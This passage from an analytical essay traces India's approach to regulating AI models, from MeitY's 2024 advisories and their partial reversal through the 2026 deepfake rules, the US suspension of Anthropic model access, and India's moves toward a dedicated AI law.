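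The evidence for a drafting error is weaker. Sinha called the March 1 advisory "poorly drafted" and compared it with a draft encryption policy that the government published in 2015, then withdrew within a month and blamed on a junior officer. Some of the rewording, such as the change from "Indian Internet" to "users in India", looks like a correction. But "explicit permission" was hardly a mistake, since Chandrasekhar later defended it for large platforms.

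*India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu 2024), a study based partly on 17 interviews with officials, executives, lawyers and other specialists, reports a different explanation. An unnamed official suggested that the March 1 advisory resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea. According to the study, MeitY generally favoured light regulation, while others in government wanted more. If the official was right, the ministry may have been glad of an excuse to retreat. But this account is convenient for MeitY and rests on a single anonymous source. It is also hard to reconcile with that of AZB, which relied on media reports and traced the contents of both advisories to discussions within MeitY about a planned Digital India Act.

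Nothing in this evidence links the decision to Casado in particular. CoinGeek's *India exempts startups in new regulation on releasing AI tools to public* included him among the critics before the reversal, and he was one of the investors CeRAI could have meant. Inc42's report on the replacement names Aravind Srinivas and Pratik Desai as critics but not Casado, and IPRMENTLAW names only Srinivas. The outcome suited Casado better than the startup exemption had, because he objected to government approval for developers of any size, but it equally suited the lawyers who had questioned the ministry's authority. Casado's post probably added to the pressure on MeitY, but there is no sign that the ministry would have decided differently without it.

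## Government approval of AI models since the advisory

MeitY did not bring back the permission requirement after March 2024, but it kept the March 15 advisory in use. On 3 September 2024, it sent intermediaries another advisory about their slowness in removing unlawful content. Khaitan & Co's *New MeitY Advisory Seeks Prompt Removal Of Prohibited Content From Platforms* (2024) reports that the ministry presented the September advisory as a continuation of those of 26 December 2023 and 15 March 2024.

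The September advisory cited a court case about deepfake videos on a social network that showed the head of India's National Stock Exchange urging people to join WhatsApp groups for share tips. The exchange told the Bombay High Court that getting such videos removed was "extremely time consuming and impracticable", and in an interim order the court gave the platform 10 hours to act on the exchange's complaints. The IT Rules allowed 36 hours after a court order or government notice. MeitY told companies to treat 36 hours as an upper limit and to act sooner.

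In November 2024 Mohanty and Sahu reported that the March 15 advisory was still in force. They found broad agreement among officials, companies and civil society that India did not need a comprehensive AI law yet, and none of the industry representatives they interviewed wanted a standalone one. But one official who worked on AI policy told them that MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks.

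### The guidelines of November 2025

MeitY released its AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. They create no new legal duties and rest on the idea that existing laws and sector regulators can handle most AI risks, with amendments where gaps appear. According to Rajagopalan in *India's AI Wedding Buffet*, the guidelines' seven principles, which include "innovation over restraint", come from a report on AI in finance that a committee of India's central bank published that August.

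The guidelines favour learning from failures over trying to prevent them all. They propose a national database of AI incidents and "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision before anyone writes rules for them. In March 2024 Chandrasekhar had wanted "a lot of rigour" before any launch, so this was close to a reversal. Rajagopalan, who leads a programme on the Indian economy at the Mercatus Center, an American research centre, calls the approach "surprisingly light-touch and sensible". Rajagopalan has an interest in the matter, having co-written a paper against premature regulation that some members of the committees had received.

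On 19 December 2025 the government told the upper house of Parliament that India did not need a single AI law for all sectors at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The government listed bias, discrimination and lack of transparency among AI's possible harms, and said the IT Act and data protection law could address many of the risks.

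### Which requests became binding

Seven weeks later, on 10 February 2026, MeitY turned part of its 2024 advice into law by amending the IT Rules. The new rules took effect on 20 February. They require visible labels on synthetic content and, as far as technically feasible, permanent metadata recording where the content came from. Platforms must also run automated tools to detect such content. A platform that fails in these duties can lose safe harbour.

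Both March 2024 advisories had called for labels and metadata on possible deepfakes, so this requirement is the clearest case of advice becoming law. The September 2024 request for quick removal also became binding. Platforms now have three hours to remove a deepfake after a court or government authority flags it, and two hours for intimate images shared without consent.

The advisories covered text as well as audio and video, but the binding rules are narrower. Their definitions concern "audio, visual or audio-visual information" that looks authentic, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). A chatbot's written answer about a politician, like the one that started the dispute in 2024, would apparently need no label. The definitions also leave out routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work.

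The advisories' other main requests were a warning that a model may be unreliable, a consent pop-up, and a ban on bias and on threats to the electoral process. Neither Rajagopalan nor The Pioneer describes anything like these in the amendment, and they appear to remain advice. The permission requirement did not return in any form.

This could change without a new AI law. The ministry's draft amendment of March 2026 would tie safe harbour to compliance with advisories. If the ministry brings it into force and applies it to existing advisories, a platform could lose safe harbour for ignoring the clause on bias. A future advisory like that of March 1 would also be much harder to ignore, although a company could still challenge its legal basis in court.

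Rajagopalan mainly criticises the February rules for taking effect before India had the means to apply them. The planned testing benchmarks and incident database were not operating, and no tool could reliably tell synthetic content from real at the scale of a large platform. The three-hour limit also leaves little time for legal review. A company that could lose safe harbour over one missed deadline will probably remove lawful posts too, including political ones. Apar Gupta had worried in 2024 about ministers controlling what Indians see online, and a government order with a three-hour deadline is a more direct means of control than a permission requirement for chatbots.

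### The American suspension order and the reaction in India

In June 2026 the United States came closer to controlling the release of AI models than India had. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points out that a US executive order of 2 June barred reading part of the order as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing". Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the Treasury secretary that researchers had used Fable 5 to get information useful for cyberattacks. On 30 June Anthropic announced, in a post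 that Willison (2026) reproduces, that the department had lifted the controls and that it would begin restoring access the next day. The Center for American Progress calls the administration's measures together a de facto licensing regime, and Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both got the government's approval for their latest models before releasing them widely.

India was Anthropic's second-largest market. The day before the order, the outsourcing company Tata Consultancy Services had announced that it would train 50,000 employees on Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. In 2024, critics of the March 1 advisory had feared that the Indian government would cut Indian companies off from foreign AI, but the US government did so instead, without warning them.

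Some prominent Indians wanted the country to build more of its own AI. Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of the software company Infosys, proposed a fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year, almost five times the government's budget for the entire five-year IndiaAI Mission. Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at the venture firm Lightspeed, thought talent and access to computing power mattered more than capital.

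Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, suggested relying on smaller and open models, including Chinese ones, because a foreign government cannot switch them off. An Indian company can run such a model on its own machines. But that also makes open models hard to control through an approval scheme. The Indian government could refuse permission to a company that offers one as a service, but it could not easily stop people from downloading the model. A strict approval rule would therefore burden most the Indian companies that followed Vembu's advice openly.

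### The move towards an AI law

The government began to change its mind in public that summer. In a June interview, Vaishnaw said that India might need a new legal framework because its IT law long predated the rise of AI. On 3 July, IT secretary S. Krishnan went further, saying that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation".

Two weeks later Krishnan cited the American restrictions as evidence that opinion had shifted. The US had been the loudest voice against regulating AI, he said, "but today they're regulating access to certain frontier models", as quoted in IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). A senior official was therefore using the suspension to argue for regulation, while Indian founders were using it to argue for independence from the United States. His remarks do not show that the suspension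 caused India's change of policy.

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. He wanted it to focus on safety and singled out deepfakes, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He repeated his view that law alone cannot govern AI and that India needs a "techno-legal" approach, which combines rules with technical tools such as watermarks and deepfake detectors. Aryan (2026) adds in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* that the minister expected industry to play a large part in carrying out the rules.

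By 23 October Vaishnaw was openly calling for a law, saying that AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" that demanded one, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). At the same event he urged the countries with the strongest AI industries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. He did not explain what had changed since December, when his government told Parliament that a single law was unnecessary.

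In early November CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, issued guidelines for auditing the security of AI systems. They sort systems into four tiers of risk, and the requirements for high-risk and critical systems apply equally to small firms and startups. According to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026), the document gives no legal basis, starting date or consequence for organisations that do not comply.

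Lawyers had raised the same objection to the March 1 advisory, so the government's drafting had improved little in two and a half years. CERT-In took the opposite approach to startups from Chandrasekhar, who had exempted them all from asking for permission. Its approach makes more sense for security, because an attacker who breaks into a small company's system at a bank or power station can do as much damage as one who breaks into Google's, and a startup's size is a poor guide to where its customers use its software. But an audit costs a small company proportionately more, which was the founders' main complaint in 2024.

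On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that MeitY's consultation paper was still not out, about four weeks after it was due. The ministry's explanation is plausible given how quickly models have advanced this year, but it could justify almost any further delay, because the models will keep improving. Krishnan had warned in July that keeping a law in step with the technology would be difficult and take time.

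### Has India proposed pre-deployment approval again?

None of the reports on the planned law mentions pre-deployment approval. Vaishnaw gave no draft obligations in October, and Krishnan spoke only of "safeguards and guardrails that AI platforms must follow". A company could follow such rules without waiting for official approval to release a model.

Two measures of autumn 2026 look a little like approval, but neither by itself gives the government a veto over an AI system's release. In its guidelines, CERT-In asks for audits, which assess a system's security. The government also plans to select the companies that may bid for AI projects in central and state departments, Aryan reports. That is a form of vetting, but it applies to what the state buys, and companies that are not selected could still sell to other customers.

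The silence on approval does not mean the government has decided against it. A proposal would most likely appear in the consultation paper, which MeitY has not published. The officials' reasons for wanting a law have also changed. In 2024 the ministry was mostly worried about bias, misinformation and an election, and it could deal with those after a model's release by ordering platforms to remove content. It now cites advanced models, and if a model can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, a check before release is more useful than a takedown order afterwards.

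There are also reasons to expect something milder than approval. The 2025 guidelines argue against regulating the technology itself, and Vaishnaw wants industry to take the main responsibility for managing the risks. According to IANS, policymakers are looking for a framework that deals with frontier models while leaving startups and researchers some flexibility. Chandrasekhar tried to make a similar distinction on X in March 2024. This time Parliament could pass a statute that properly defines a large platform or a frontier model and gives the government the licensing power that lawyers failed to find in the IT Act.

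### Casado and his firm since 2024

In December 2024, according to Brice, Casado said he no longer wanted to drive the conversation about AI regulation. He continued to take part in it, however. In *The State of American AI Policy*, a podcast released in August 2025, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) discussed how American policy had moved from talk of pausing AI to trying to win a race. They criticised earlier executive orders for discouraging innovation and thought people had been wrong to compare open models with nuclear weapons.

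Casado makes a fuller case in a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, an undated episode with the firm's chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, and its head of AI policy, Matt Perault. They want governments to regulate harmful uses of AI, but not the development of models until people understand its marginal risks better. One speaker argues that rules on development create "tremendous loopholes", because lawmakers have to define AI and every definition so far has become outdated.

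India's attempt to define "under-testing / unreliable" models illustrates this problem well, perhaps better than any of the American bills. But regulating uses would not have prevented the quarrel over Gemini, because Rule 3(1)(b) already concerns content, whatever software produced it. Rules on use also work badly when the harm is sudden and the user is hard to find. Hacking is already a crime, for example, so another ban would do little to stop an anonymous group abroad from carrying out an AI-assisted attack.

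By February 2026, senior White House officials regularly called Andreessen Horowitz before any other outside firm about AI policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). In June, as the administration tightened its controls, co-founder Marc Andreessen published an article that accepted narrow regulation for safety and trust but opposed layers of bureaucratic procedure. This account comes from a blog post, *A16z's Marc Andreessen Defends Targeted AI Regulation* (fabiopempy, 2026), which gives too little detail to tell whether he would consider government approval of frontier models narrow regulation or bureaucracy.

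Searches found no comment by Casado on the June order. His later statements are consistent with his 2024 post, since a permission requirement applies to a model before anyone has misused it. They are also more conditional, because waiting "until" the marginal risks are better understood allows for rules on development later. Help with cyberattacks is the kind of danger his test covers, unlike a chatbot's description of Modi. Whether Fable 5 met the test would depend on how much it added to what attackers could already do with other tools.
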